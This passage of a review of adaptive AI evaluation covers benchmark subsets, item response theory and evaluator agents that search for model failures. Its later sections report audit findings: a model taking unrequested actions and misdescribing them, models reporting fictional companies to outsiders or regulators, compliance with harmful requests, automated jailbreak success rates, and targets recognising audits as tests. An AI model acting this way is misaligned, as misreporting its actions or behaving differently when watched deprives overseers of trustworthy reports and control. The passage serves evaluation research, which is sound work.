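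Careful selection of prompts helps more when the subset is very small. *FlashEval* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) ranked image generators and measured agreement with the full ranking by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and about 0 for an unrelated one. For generators not used to choose the prompts, tau was 0.35 with ten random prompts and 0.80 with ten found by a computer search. With 100 prompts, it was 0.69 and 0.87. Every generator got the same chosen prompts, so selection can help a great deal even without adapting the test to each generator. But the search first requires full results from other generators.

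The best choice of test items also depends on what the test is meant to measure. *HoloCosm* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept a fifth of each benchmark's items, chosen to preserve scores on one measure. On the other measures, these subsets did worse than random ones of the same size in 70% to 98% of comparisons, depending on the method. Evaluation Agent avoids this problem by drawing new samples for each question, but its videos for one dimension may be poorly suited to judging another. The full benchmark's larger collection is safer to reuse.

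Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) studied small subsets of language-model benchmarks in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, no selection method could put two models whose full scores differ by 3.5 points in the right order at least 80% of the time. Separating models of similar ability often took as many as 250 questions, and at that size random sampling was competitive with the other methods.

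Matched budgets also matter when evaluating image-generation agents. Researchers usually compare agents that generate and revise several images with a generator that gets one attempt. *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (2026) compares them with a simple system that also makes several images and keeps the best, using the same tools and budget. Picking the best image accounted for most of the reported gains of four agents on two benchmarks. On a third benchmark, planning and rewriting the prompts still added about 12 points.

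Most of Evaluation Agent's elevenfold saving on video probably comes from accepting a rougher answer based on fewer samples. Adapting the test could also help, by using more samples for generators near a tier boundary and fewer for those clearly inside a tier. But the Plan Agent has no numerical rule for doing this, and the published results don't show that it does so.

### What agreement with a benchmark can prove

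Even a perfect match with VBench would show only that the agent can reach VBench's answer with less testing. Using VBench as the reference means counting every disagreement as the agent's error, even if the agent is right and VBench is wrong.

Suppose a benchmark puts 85 of 100 generators in the tier that careful users would choose, and an agent agrees with the benchmark on 80 of the 100. The agent could be right about as many as 95 generators, if its 20 disagreements correct all 15 of the benchmark's mistakes, or as few as 65, if it repeats those 15 mistakes and adds 20 of its own. The 80% agreement rate therefore doesn't show which method is more accurate.

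In the restricted mode, the agent is unlikely to improve on the benchmark. It uses VBench's prompts and tools, so its results share their faults, and if it ran every prompt, its score would approach the benchmark's own. Any improvement would have to come from the open mode, which the tier comparisons did not cover.

Showing that the agent is better than the benchmark would require a third source of evidence. Researchers could ask people to use several generators for their own work, then check whether the agent's verdicts or the benchmark's scores better predict which generators people prefer. Huang and colleagues did part of this for VBench by asking people to choose the better of two videos on each dimension. Their preferences correlated closely with VBench's scores, but the study compared only four generators. Four generators can be ranked in 24 ways, so the two rankings would match perfectly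 on a given dimension by chance about 4% of the time.

For the image generators they tested, Li and colleagues' system reproduced every rank on a leaderboard based on human votes. Agreement with human votes is closer to what a user wants to know than agreement with an automatic score, but this was not an independent test. Li and colleagues kept only the human rankings that broadly agreed with the leaderboard, and used those rankings to reduce the weight of the model judge's verdicts when it disagreed with people, so some of the agreement was built into the method.

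## Adaptive tests drawn from a fixed question bank

A test can adapt without an agent. In computerized adaptive testing, which education researchers developed for human exams, a formula picks each question based on the answers so far. All the questions come from a fixed bank, such as an existing benchmark, and keep their answer keys. The formula uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a test-taker's ability from its answers to questions of known difficulty. This method can therefore adjust the result for question difficulty, which Evaluation Agent cannot do.

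### Choosing one question

The two-parameter model, a common version, gives the chance P that a target answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The target's ability is θ and the question's difficulty is b. Both use the same scale, so a target has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. The question's discrimination, a, sets how quickly that chance changes with ability. A target one unit above a question's difficulty has an 82% chance of answering correctly if a = 1.5, but 62% if a = 0.5.

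The expected contribution of one answer to the estimate of θ is the question's information:

I = a²P(1 − P)

Suppose the current estimate is θ = 1 and four questions remain.

| Question | a | b | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.56 |
| B | 1.5 | −2 | 99% | 0.024 |
| C | 1.5 | 3 | 5% | 0.10 |
| D | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.06 |

The program picks A, which carries 23 times as much information as B. The target would almost certainly get B right and C wrong, so neither answer would add much. D has the right difficulty, but strong targets do only slightly better on it than weak ones.

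### Updating the estimate and stopping

After each answer, the program finds the ability θ that best fits all the answers so far. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) combines the answers with a starting assumption about how abilities are spread. Without that assumption, a target that got its first question right would have an infinite estimated ability.

Suppose the starting assumption is a bell curve centred on θ = 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A correct answer to question A raises the estimate to 1.49 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.51, so the next question will probably have a difficulty near 1.5 or 0.5. Either answer reduces the standard error from 1 to 0.82. A correct answer to B would raise the estimate to only 1.02.

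Leaving the starting assumption aside, the standard error after n questions is:

SE = 1 / √(I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ)

For a target with θ = 1, reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 20 questions like A or 450 like B.

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of questions. Another is to stop when the standard error falls below a threshold. Hofmann and colleagues tried a threshold equal to the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. They tested copies of the language model OLMo1-7B saved at different points in its training. The earliest copies needed about 20 questions, and some from the middle of training needed more than 80. The standard error is calculated from a and b, so errors in those values make it less reliable.

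### Why different questions can share one scale

Suppose one target gets half the questions right on a set with difficulty b = 2, and another gets half right on a set with b = −1. Both score 50%, but their estimated abilities are about 2 and −1. Because the formula separates ability from difficulty, researchers can directly compare systems that answered different questions. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommends using this advantage in AI testing.

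However, *Position* (2025), a paper on what "capability" means in AI evaluation, points out that two models with equal accuracy on a benchmark can receive different ability estimates. For example, suppose two questions both have b = 0, but one has a = 2 and the other has a = 0.5. A model that gets only the first right has an estimated ability of 0.86, and one that gets only the second right has −0.86, although each scored 50%.

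The raw score on an adaptive test isn't an estimate of the benchmark score either, because the program keeps choosing questions that the target has about an even chance of answering. To recover the benchmark score, researchers keep the observed results and fill in the rest with predictions:

estimated score = (correct answers + sum of P over the unasked questions) / N

N is the number of questions in the bank. If a target gets 5 of 10 questions right and the model predicts an average of 80% on the other 90, the estimate is (5 + 72) / 100, or 77%.

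All of this depends on good values of a and b, which researchers estimate from earlier models' answers in a step called calibration. By convention, zero on the ability scale is the average ability of the calibration models, so an ability of 1 on one bank need not equal an ability of 1 on a bank calibrated with other models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks have fewer test-takers and far more questions than the human examinations for which statisticians designed the usual estimation tools, and that the AI test-takers' abilities often cluster.

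The questions also have to behave the same way for a new target as they did for the calibration models. A question shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looks for this between translations of the same benchmark. It could also arise if a new model had seen some of the questions in training, because the model would answer them from memory and the formula would overestimate its ability.

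Person-fit statistics are a partial check because they flag a target whose pattern of answers is unlikely under the statistical model, such as one that fails easy questions and passes hard ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a 2026 project that calibrated more than 5,000 safety questions on 192 language models, includes these statistics among its auditing tools. The project predicted models' performance using 1% to 3% of the questions.

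Even well-behaved questions become less useful as models improve. Calibration assigns the same maximum difficulty to every question that no calibration model answered correctly. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a target model stronger than every calibration model soon reaches those questions, and the formula can't separate the harder ones from the easier ones. The bank then needs new results from stronger models.

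### Fluid Benchmarking against random subsets

Hofmann and colleagues compared their method, Fluid Benchmarking, with random question subsets of the same size. This comparison is missing for Evaluation Agent. They used 102 models to calibrate six language-model benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and then tested six other models, using 61 to 94 copies of each saved during training.

The validity measure was how far the copies' ranks on one benchmark were from their ranks on a second benchmark of the same ability. The other measure was how much a model's results jumped between one saved copy and the next. Lower is better on both.

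| Measure | Method | 10 questions | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | Random questions, scored by accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Rank distance | Random questions, scored by ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Rank distance | Adaptive questions, scored by ability | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Variation between copies | Random questions, scored by accuracy | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
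| Variation between copies | Random questions, scored by ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Variation between copies | Adaptive questions, scored by ability | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

With 100 questions, the full method reduced rank distance by 8.2. Scoring by ability accounted for 6.3 of that and adaptive selection for 1.9. A team that mainly wants a better ranking could therefore get most of the benefit by scoring a random subset with item response theory. Adaptive selection mattered more for steady results, accounting for 11.7 of the total 13.7 reduction in variation.

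The method also avoids many faulty questions. If a question's answer key is wrong, better models don't match it more often, so the question gets a low discrimination value and the program rarely selects it. In 100-question MMLU tests, random selection included an average of 0.75 questions with known label errors, compared with 0.01 for Fluid Benchmarking.

Adaptive tests suit these targets unusually well. A model early in training answers almost at random, while the finished model may answer most of the same questions correctly, so no single short test fits both. Developers choosing between finished models usually face a much narrower range of abilities, so they gain less from matching the questions to each model.

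### Ranking models with 2% of the items

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to tasks scored anywhere from 0 to 1, such as summaries and translations. The formula for *P* now gives the expected score, and actual scores vary around it. All items in a dataset share one value of *a* for each scoring method.

Their program also stops differently. It tests several models together and calculates the probability that model i is better than model j from their estimates and standard errors:

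P(θᵢ > θⱼ) = Φ((θ̂ᵢ − θ̂ⱼ) / √(SEᵢ² + SEⱼ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a hat marks an estimate. If two models have estimates of 1.2 and 0.6 and standard errors of 0.3, the probability is 92%. That is below the 95% confidence level that Balkır and colleagues required, so testing continues. If the standard errors fall to 0.2, the probability rises to 98% and the program can move on. The program uses few items on models that are far apart, and when both models in a close pair need more testing, it prioritizes the cheaper one. Pairs still unsettled when the budget runs out count as ties.

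Balkır and colleagues tested this on nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, using five datasets. In each trial they ranked four models and used 17 others for calibration. The program used an average of 87 items for all four models together, or 2% of a full evaluation. Its rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.75 with the full results, compared with 0.62 for the same number of random items and 0.71 for a fixed set of the most informative items. Four models form six pairs, so a tau of 0.75 means the program put an average of 0.75 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.14 for random items.

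The program used 2% of the items, and its confident judgments about pairs were right 99% of the time. But it reported 51% of pairs as ties, while the full evaluation left only 26% unresolved.

The adaptive test came first on four of the nine combinations, but the fixed set did better than it on four others. The adaptive test had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar model families. Balkır and colleagues calibrated the items on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked one model each from Mistral, Qwen and Amazon. The adaptive test averaged a tau of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the fixed set. The fixed set ranked the three models perfectly on five combinations but put them in nearly reverse order on both versions of TruthfulQA, with no sign that anything was wrong. With only three models, one reversed pair lowers tau by two-thirds, so the averages are rough.

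The 2% excludes calibration, for which Balkır and colleagues ran each of 17 models at four randomness settings, the equivalent of 68 full evaluations. Each later test saves 98% of a full run, so the method breaks even after about 70 adaptive tests. For one set of medical articles, calibration cost $227, a full evaluation $3.46 per model and an adaptive test about 5 cents. A public leaderboard or a team that tests every new version of a product would recover the cost quickly, but someone comparing three models once would not.

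### When a simple model does worse than chance selection

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's developers repeatedly ran a 519-question benchmark, which took about three hours each time. The study calibrated several methods for estimating the pass rate on 287 runs from the first four weeks, then tested them on 287 later runs. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points.

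| Questions run | Random subset | Fixed subset spread over difficulty | Simple adaptive model | Richer adaptive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The simple model gives each run a single ability score and treats all questions as equally discriminating. It therefore picks the questions closest in difficulty to the current estimate, whatever they test. After 50 questions, it predicts the other 469 results from that score. If an update makes the agent better at finding data but worse at analysing it, one score can't describe both changes, and the estimate will be too high if the first 50 questions mostly concern finding data. A random subset is more likely to include both kinds of question.

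The richer model gives each run several abilities and each question a separate discrimination for each ability. The test can then select questions about the abilities that earlier questions left uncertain. She and Lin changed both the number of abilities and the treatment of discrimination, so their results don't show which change helped more. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results on public benchmarks with several abilities than with one ability per benchmark. A team considering an adaptive test can compare the two models on its own past runs, with a random subset of questions as the baseline.

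The richer adaptive model was the most accurate, but the team deployed the fixed subset. With the subset, developers could run all the questions in parallel and see which ones changed from pass to fail between versions. An adaptive test can't pick the next question until the previous one is answered. If one task takes five minutes, 200 tasks in sequence take nearly 17 hours, much longer than the full benchmark takes in parallel. Testing in small batches would reduce the delay but leave fewer chances to adapt.

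The fixed subset also worked on five other families of agents without new calibration. With 200 questions, its average error on them was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random subsets. She and Lin did not test whether the adaptive models transfer equally well.

### When adaptive estimates become unstable

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and warns that adaptive estimates become unstable when a few questions receive very large weights. Some methods pick informative questions more often and correct for this by weighting each result by the inverse of the question's chance of being picked, so a question with a 1% chance gets a weight of 100.

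Suppose a test has 50 questions, 48 with a weight of 2 and two with a weight of 100. Those two make up 68% of the total weight. A standard formula for the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives about 4. The test uses 50 questions but is roughly as precise as a random sample of four, and a different answer to either of the two heavily weighted questions can change the score by about a third.

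Fluid Benchmarking doesn't use these weights, but a related problem can affect it. Some questions' values of a are too high by chance, especially if few models took part in the calibration. Because the program favours questions with a high a, it will tend to select these and overestimate its own precision. Ling and colleagues likewise warn in their survey that a short test's rankings can be unreliable if the calibration models are few or similar in ability.

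A practical way to check an adaptive test is to repeat it. If the scores differ noticeably, the survey recommends calibrating again, choosing more of the questions at random, or running the full benchmark. Repetition can't detect an error that affects every run equally, such as an outdated difficulty value, so comparing the estimate with an occasional full run is also useful.

### Compared with an evaluator agent

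Once researchers have calibrated a question bank, choosing each question takes only arithmetic, so there is no planning model to pay for. The same answers always lead to the same next question, so the selection adds no randomness. The result comes with a standard error and a place on a scale shared with other targets. Evaluation Agent provides neither, but it can avoid most of the work of running a video benchmark without first collecting dozens of models' answers to every question.

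Like One-Eval, however, the program can't write new questions to find the cause of a failure. After a wrong answer to a percentage problem, it lowers its estimate of θ and picks an easier problem, which may be on a different topic, such as train times. A person can look for a pattern in the wrong answers, but the program chose the questions to measure ability, so they may include only one about percentages.

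Some systems combine the two approaches. In AutoJudger, listed in the survey by Ling and colleagues, an agent chooses questions from a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, and an item response model estimates the tested models' ability. If the agent chooses questions based only on earlier answers and the questions' difficulty values are right, a poor choice wastes a question but doesn't bias the estimate.

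## How evaluator agents search for a target's failures

When the target gets a percentage problem wrong, an agent that searches for failures writes more such problems until it can describe when the target fails, whereas an adaptive test of ability moves on. Developers want this kind of test before a release, when one serious fault can matter more than a good average score. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, cite an AI lab whose new model agreed with users too readily, a fault that surfaced only after release despite extensive testing.

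An evaluator agent chooses tests that the target is likely to fail, so its results can't show how often the target fails in ordinary use. It can find faults that a fixed benchmark would have missed and describe them well enough for someone to fix. But it is hard to know whether a fault is real, because the agent often writes both the question and the correct answer, and its own mistakes can look like the target's.

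### From wrong answers to a pattern

Brown and colleagues' method, task elicitation, starts from an existing benchmark:

1. The target answers the benchmark's questions, and the program saves its answers and written reasoning.
2. A second language model, the profiler, reads a selection of right and wrong answers. It proposes a pattern of failure in words and writes a new question to test it.
3. A model judge checks that the question makes sense and that its answer key is correct. The program also discards questions that are too similar to earlier ones.
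4. The target answers the new question. If it gets the answer wrong, the program keeps the question as evidence of a weakness.
5. At the end, the program groups the questions it kept and sums up each group in a phrase.

The output is a list of hundreds of phrases, each backed by questions. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini was prone to errors when a question repeated a false statement, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet exaggerated the link between quantum computing and artificial general intelligence. Both models are old, so these examples illustrate the kind of finding to expect rather than current faults. A fixed benchmark would have exposed the second fault only if someone had thought to combine those two subjects.

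The quantum finding comes from a test of forecasting that needs no answer key. The target estimates the probability a of one event, the probability b of a second event if the first happens, and the probability c of both. The laws of probability require that ab = c. Brown and colleagues measure the violation as:

v = |ab − c| / √(D + β)

D = ab(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)) + c(1 − c)

D allows for random error in the estimates, and β is a small constant. If a target answers 50% for a, 60% for b and 50% for c, then ab is 30%, c is 20 points too high and v is about 0.32. The profiler starts with the ten question sets that gave the worst results out of 100 existing ones, and writes new sets until 30 of them have a v above 0.30. It then writes 30 more like those.

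Even when a test has no answer key, a carelessly written question can create a false failure. An example in the profiler's instructions asks for the chance that the Netherlands wins at least three medals in men's track and field at the 2028 Olympics, given that a Dutch pole vaulter breaks the world record. The matching question about both events has a title that mentions only men's field events and text that mentions the World Championships. The questions are about different competitions, so even a perfectly consistent forecaster should give answers that break the rule.

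On legal questions, the profiler wrote harder questions when it could read the target's reasoning than when it saw randomly chosen examples, but reading the reasoning didn't help with questions about common misconceptions. A stronger profiler also found more failures. With GPT-4o as the target, DeepSeek-R1 reached an average violation of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for Llama-3.1-70B. In a test of 50 harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 32% under task elicitation and 12% under PAIR, an older automated method, though task elicitation also had earlier successful attempts to learn from.

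Many of the failures recurred in other models, and weaker models usually failed the questions that a strong model had failed. Forecasting questions aimed at o1-mini were an exception, perhaps because o1-mini was a poor forecaster and failed even easy questions. Producing about 50 successful questions took only roughly a million input tokens, but Brown and colleagues call the question sets small and noisy compared with ordinary benchmarks.

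### When the answer key is wrong

One of the published legal questions is how accurate a company's statements must be before a merger can close. The contract clause requires them to be true, except for errors too small to have a "Material Adverse Effect" on the company. The profiler's answer key gives "Accurate in all respects, without regard to any exceptions", although the clause contains an exception. A target that chose the option allowing for exceptions noted in the agreement would be marked wrong even though its answer was better.

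The profiler had set out to write a question with several layers of conditions that could confuse the target. Such a question can also confuse the model that writes the answer key and the model that checks it. Brown and colleagues had people check the invented personas in a test of online harassment, but the only checks they describe for the questions themselves were done by language models.

Searching for failures makes such errors more damaging, because it keeps the questions that the target appears to get wrong. Let e be the share of questions whose faulty keys get past the check, f the chance that the target's answer disagrees with a faulty key, and p the target's failure rate on sound questions. The share of recorded failures that are false is:

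ef / (ef + (1 − e)p)

Suppose the profiler writes 1,000 questions, 5% have faulty keys, and the target disagrees with 90% of those keys.

| Target's failure rate on sound questions | Real failures | False failures | False share of all recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 285 | 45 | 14% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 2% | 19 | 45 | 70% |

The same faulty answer keys would change a fixed benchmark score by at most five points, but they can make up most of the findings in a search, and their share grows as targets improve. A fixed benchmark also has many users who may notice a bad question over the years, whereas a newly written question may never have been read by a human.

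### Checking the test and repeating the failure

In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) check both the test and the explanation of the failure. Their targets are agents that work in a computer environment, so each test consists of files, an instruction and a script that checks the result. They tested 22 combinations of a language model and a harness, the software that runs the model as an agent.

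ProbeAgent begins with benchmark tasks that the target has failed. A builder model writes a variant of a task, along with a reference solution. The variant must pass two main checks before the target sees it. First, its grading script must accept the reference solution and reject an agent that does nothing. Then a separate reviewer model reads the instruction and the script for faults that a trial run can't reveal.

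In 1,451 rounds of building variants, the trial run rejected 349 and the reviewer another 638, or 68% in total. In 565 rounds, the reviewer found a shortcut that would earn a pass without the intended work. In 255 rounds, the script enforced a requirement missing from the instruction, so a target could do everything it was asked and still fail. A test can also be unsound even if its script works. One builder turned a question about which scientist first predicted thinking machines into an unrelated code-editing task, and a script could have checked that task correctly.

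A manual audit of 20 environments still found one with a wrong expected answer and five more with an ambiguous output format, such as a script that required items in an order the instruction never specified. With so small a sample, the true share of environments with a wrong expected answer could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. Huang and colleagues also classified 940 recorded failures and attributed 95% to the target's work and the rest to formatting or the harness. The two results are compatible because a target can make a real mistake in an environment that also has an ambiguous format.

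After a failure, a language model reads the trajectory and proposes a cause. For example, if an agent calculates a total from a spreadsheet but stops before saving the required report, the model might propose that the agent treats the calculation as the end of the job. ProbeAgent then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change everything else, such as a database query whose result the agent must save. The explanation gains support if the agent again stops before saving, but not if it saves the file with the wrong sum.

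An explanation needs at least three sibling tasks to receive a verdict. Of Huang and colleagues' 239 explanations, 119 reached this stage before the budget ran out.

| Result on the sibling tasks | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in at least two-thirds of them | 20 |
| The error recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| The error never recurred | 48 |
| Fewer than three sibling tasks were available | 25 |

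Just over half of the 94 explanations with enough siblings never recurred. A plausible explanation of one failure is therefore weak evidence of a general fault, which is a reason for caution about systems that don't check for recurrence.

The verdicts are uncertain. An error counts as recurring in a task if it appears in any run of that task, and the search normally runs each task three times. An error that an agent makes in 30% of runs will appear in 66% of tasks (1 − 0.7³) and has a 73% chance of meeting the two-thirds standard with three siblings. An error that occurs in 10% of runs has a 39% chance of not appearing in any of the siblings' nine runs. So "never recurred" can mean that an error is rare, and the top row of the table can include errors that don't occur in most runs.

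The full search used 347 generated environments and produced 1,244 explained failures. ProbeAgent sorted these by cause into 565 groups, and for 536 of them it wrote a description that fitted every member and excluded the most similar failures outside the group. Of the 565 groups, 361 contain a single failure and only 33 are linked to sibling tests that met the two-thirds standard, so the 536 descriptions do not represent 536 confirmed faults.

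Two human annotators judged whether descriptions matched 30 failures. On average, they accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of similar descriptions taken from other groups. This suggests that the descriptions are accurate, but not that the faults will recur.

The descriptions are more useful than broad labels because they separate failures that a developer would fix in different ways. Huang and colleagues compared them with a fixed list of eight failure categories, using 961 of the failures. The category "incomplete" covered 264 failures, which ProbeAgent had divided among 163 groups. In one group, agents kept planning a necessary action but never took it, while in another they kept researching and never wrote the file.

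Only 27 of the 565 groups of failures included failures from more than one target, meaning a combination of model and harness. Pairs of targets that differed only in model version or harness were more likely to share a group (4 of 9 pairs) than other pairs were (26 of 181). Each target faced tests built around its own failures, so the low overlap doesn't show that the targets' faults are very different.

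### Starting from the target's code

The search can also begin before the target has failed anything. The system in Komoravolu and Mrini's *Agent-Testing Agent* (2026) first reads the target's program. It maps the steps a conversation can take and looks for likely trouble, such as a step the program can never reach or an error with no fallback. It also interviews the developer, one question at a time, and searches the web for papers and bug reports on similar systems. It then uses these findings to draw up a list of suspected weaknesses, and the developer can correct the list.

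It then tests each weakness in a series of three conversations, playing a different user each time. After each conversation, a language model gives the target a score s from 1 to 10, and the system uses the scores to set the difficulty d of the next conversation:

q_k = d_k + 3(2σ((s_k − 5.5) / 2) − 1), kept between 1 and 10

w_k = exp(−|s_k − 5.5| / 3)

d_(k+1) = (w_1 q_1 + … + w_k q_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

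Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), q_k is the difficulty estimated from conversation k, and w_k is its weight. The first conversation has a difficulty of 5.5. If the target scores 8, the difficulty rises to 7.2 for the second conversation. If it then scores 4, the estimate from the second conversation is 6.1, and the weighted average gives the third conversation a difficulty of 6.5. Middling scores get the most weight because, as in item response theory, they are the most informative. The difficulty after the last conversation is the target's score for that weakness, so a high score means the target coped well.

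Komoravolu and Mrini tested a travel planner and an agent that writes Wikipedia-style articles. They compared the results with those of ten professional annotators, who each held three conversations with each agent. The annotators took ten days, while the system took 20 to 30 minutes. The table shows the results for the travel planner.

| Possible weakness | Annotators who reported it | System's score (10 is best) |
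|---|---|---|
| Forgetting or contradicting earlier details | 7 | 7.2 |
| Tone | 5 | Not tested |
| Handling the user's constraints | 5 | 6.3 |
| Structure and formatting | 2 | Not tested |
| Speed | 1 | 6.9 |
| Contradictory constraints | 0 | 8.9 |
| Nonsensical input | 0 | 8.7 |
| Returning to the subject after a digression | 0 | 8.7 |
| Ambiguous references | 0 | 8.2 |
| Unsafe or illegal requests | 0 | 5.8 |

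Komoravolu and Mrini conclude that the system found more diverse and severe failures than the annotators did, but the table gives this only limited support. The system covered five topics that no annotator raised, but the travel planner handled four of them well. The evidence from the article writer is stronger, with scores of 3.5 for contradictory constraints and 5.6 for overconfidence. No annotator reported either problem. The system missed complaints about tone for both agents.

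The comparison covers categories and average scores, so it doesn't show how many of the individual faults were real. The same model both writes and scores a conversation. Komoravolu and Mrini consider this necessary because the scorer has to know what each test was for. But a scorer that knows which fault to look for may be too ready to report it. They also acknowledge that using language models on both sides is circular.

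Komoravolu and Mrini also ran the system without code analysis or web search to measure the value of this preparation. It listed fewer and vaguer weaknesses, and its scores changed a great deal. The article writer's citation score fell from 6.0 to 1.7, while its score for remembering context rose from 4.3 to 8.5. Each score comes from only about three conversations, so chance may account for some of these changes. Komoravolu and Mrini did not try the tests on other agents. Other agents probably would not share faults specific to one program's code, and a general benchmark would be unlikely to test for them.

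### Test suites that grow out of regulations

*AgenticEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a legal or policy document. One agent splits the document into single rules and searches the web for examples of what each rule allows and forbids. Another writes questions about each rule, including open, multiple-choice and true-or-false versions and one in which the user tries to get around the rule. A model judge marks the target's answers against criteria that come with the questions. A fourth agent then reads the passes and failures and directs the next round of questions towards the target's weak points. An organisation can supply its own policy and get a test for it, even if no existing benchmark covers it.

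The experiment covered 11 models and three documents: the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework for managing AI risks and a set of principles for Singapore's financial sector. GPT-5's pass rate on the AI Act tests fell from 72.5% to 36.4% over three rounds. The system makes each round harder on purpose, so the final rate doesn't measure how much of the law GPT-5 complies with.

Wang and colleagues also ran a version that didn't learn from the target's failures, which comes close to a comparison with a fixed list. GPT-5 passed 48.6% of that version's tests. If this figure is comparable with the other two, learning from failures accounts for 12 points of the 36-point fall, and something else, such as harder questions in general, accounts for the other 24.

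To check the judge, people labelled 100 cases for each document, and the judge matched their labels in 88% to 91% of them. This tests how well the judge marks answers, but not whether the questions follow from the law. For example, the AI Act restricts the use of systems that identify people remotely in public places, while the target only answers questions about such systems. Wang and colleagues describe the agent's reading of a regulation as a technical interpretation with no legal authority. Scores also fell for other models, but this doesn't show that the models share faults, because each faced questions aimed at its own weak points.

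### Simulating the whole setting

Some failures appear only when a target has a job, colleagues, documents and the power to act. Building such a setting by hand takes a long time, so Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has an auditor agent invent it. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to study whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic later handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the results would not depend on a company whose own models are among the targets.

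A researcher supplies a seed, which is a short description of a situation to explore. One example in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation is about flattery towards a user in a manic episode. From a one-paragraph seed, the auditor invents the user, writes the target's background instructions and starts the conversation. If the target tries to use a tool, such as an email program, the auditor makes up the result. The auditor chooses each move based on what the target just did, and it can return to an earlier point and try another approach. By default, an audit lasts at most 30 turns.

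In Petri, a separate judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 qualities, such as deception or flattery, citing the messages that support each score. Petri marks the most worrying transcripts for people to read. It has no answer key that could be wrong, but it also has no automatic test of whether a failure would recur, so it relies on the judge's score and then a human reading to check each failure.

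Anthropic first used Petri to compare 14 models on 111 seeds. *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181. Two auditor models each ran every seed once, which gave 362 transcripts per target, and three judge models scored each transcript. Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly for comparisons, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds invite the behaviour being scored. It doesn't report how many individual failures people confirmed. Reading the transcripts revealed patterns that the average scores would have hidden. For instance, Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when asked, and it did so more often than any other target.

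An Anthropic study of whistleblowing shows how this flexibility can reveal more than a fixed list. In the first trial, several models that came across apparent wrongdoing in a fictional company tried to report it to outsiders. A fixed test with a single scenario would have recorded only that, and some readers might have approved of the behavior. Anthropic then varied the scenario. Models reported less when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, or when the company's leaders were not involved. Some also tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggests these models were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. The variations also test that explanation, much like ProbeAgent's sibling tasks.

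A failure in a simulation matters most if the target would do the same in real use, but targets can often recognise an audit. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed targets pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the audit in 10% of pairs and GPT-5.5 in 1%. The researchers then had the auditor draft several versions of each move, revise them after criticism from a copy of the target, and use the most realistic one. The figures rose to 26% and 6%, so the targets could still usually tell audits from real use.

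The more realistic audits changed which failures appeared. Ordinary audits had exaggerated GPT-5.5's faults. Its worst scores in them came largely from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in scenarios where it had no one to turn to. When the scenario included someone it could reach, it raised the problem internally, and its overall score for concerning behaviour improved. Ordinary audits had also missed some of Claude Sonnet 4.6's faults. It did worse in the realistic audits, where it went along with harmful requests that looked like routine work, although it had refused when the harm was obvious.

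Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran longer audits, with 235 turns instead of 30, using a similar amount of computing. The worst stretches of these audits contained more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits did, but targets recognised them as tests much more easily. The researchers recommend longer audits for finding as much bad behaviour as possible, and realistic ones when a target might behave better because it knows it is being tested.

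## Comparing targets that were given different tests

Suppose a target fails on 1% of its users' cases. An adaptive tester searches for weak spots and records 20 failures in 50 attempts. That 40% failure rate measures how well the search worked on this target, and users should still expect about 1% of their cases to fail.

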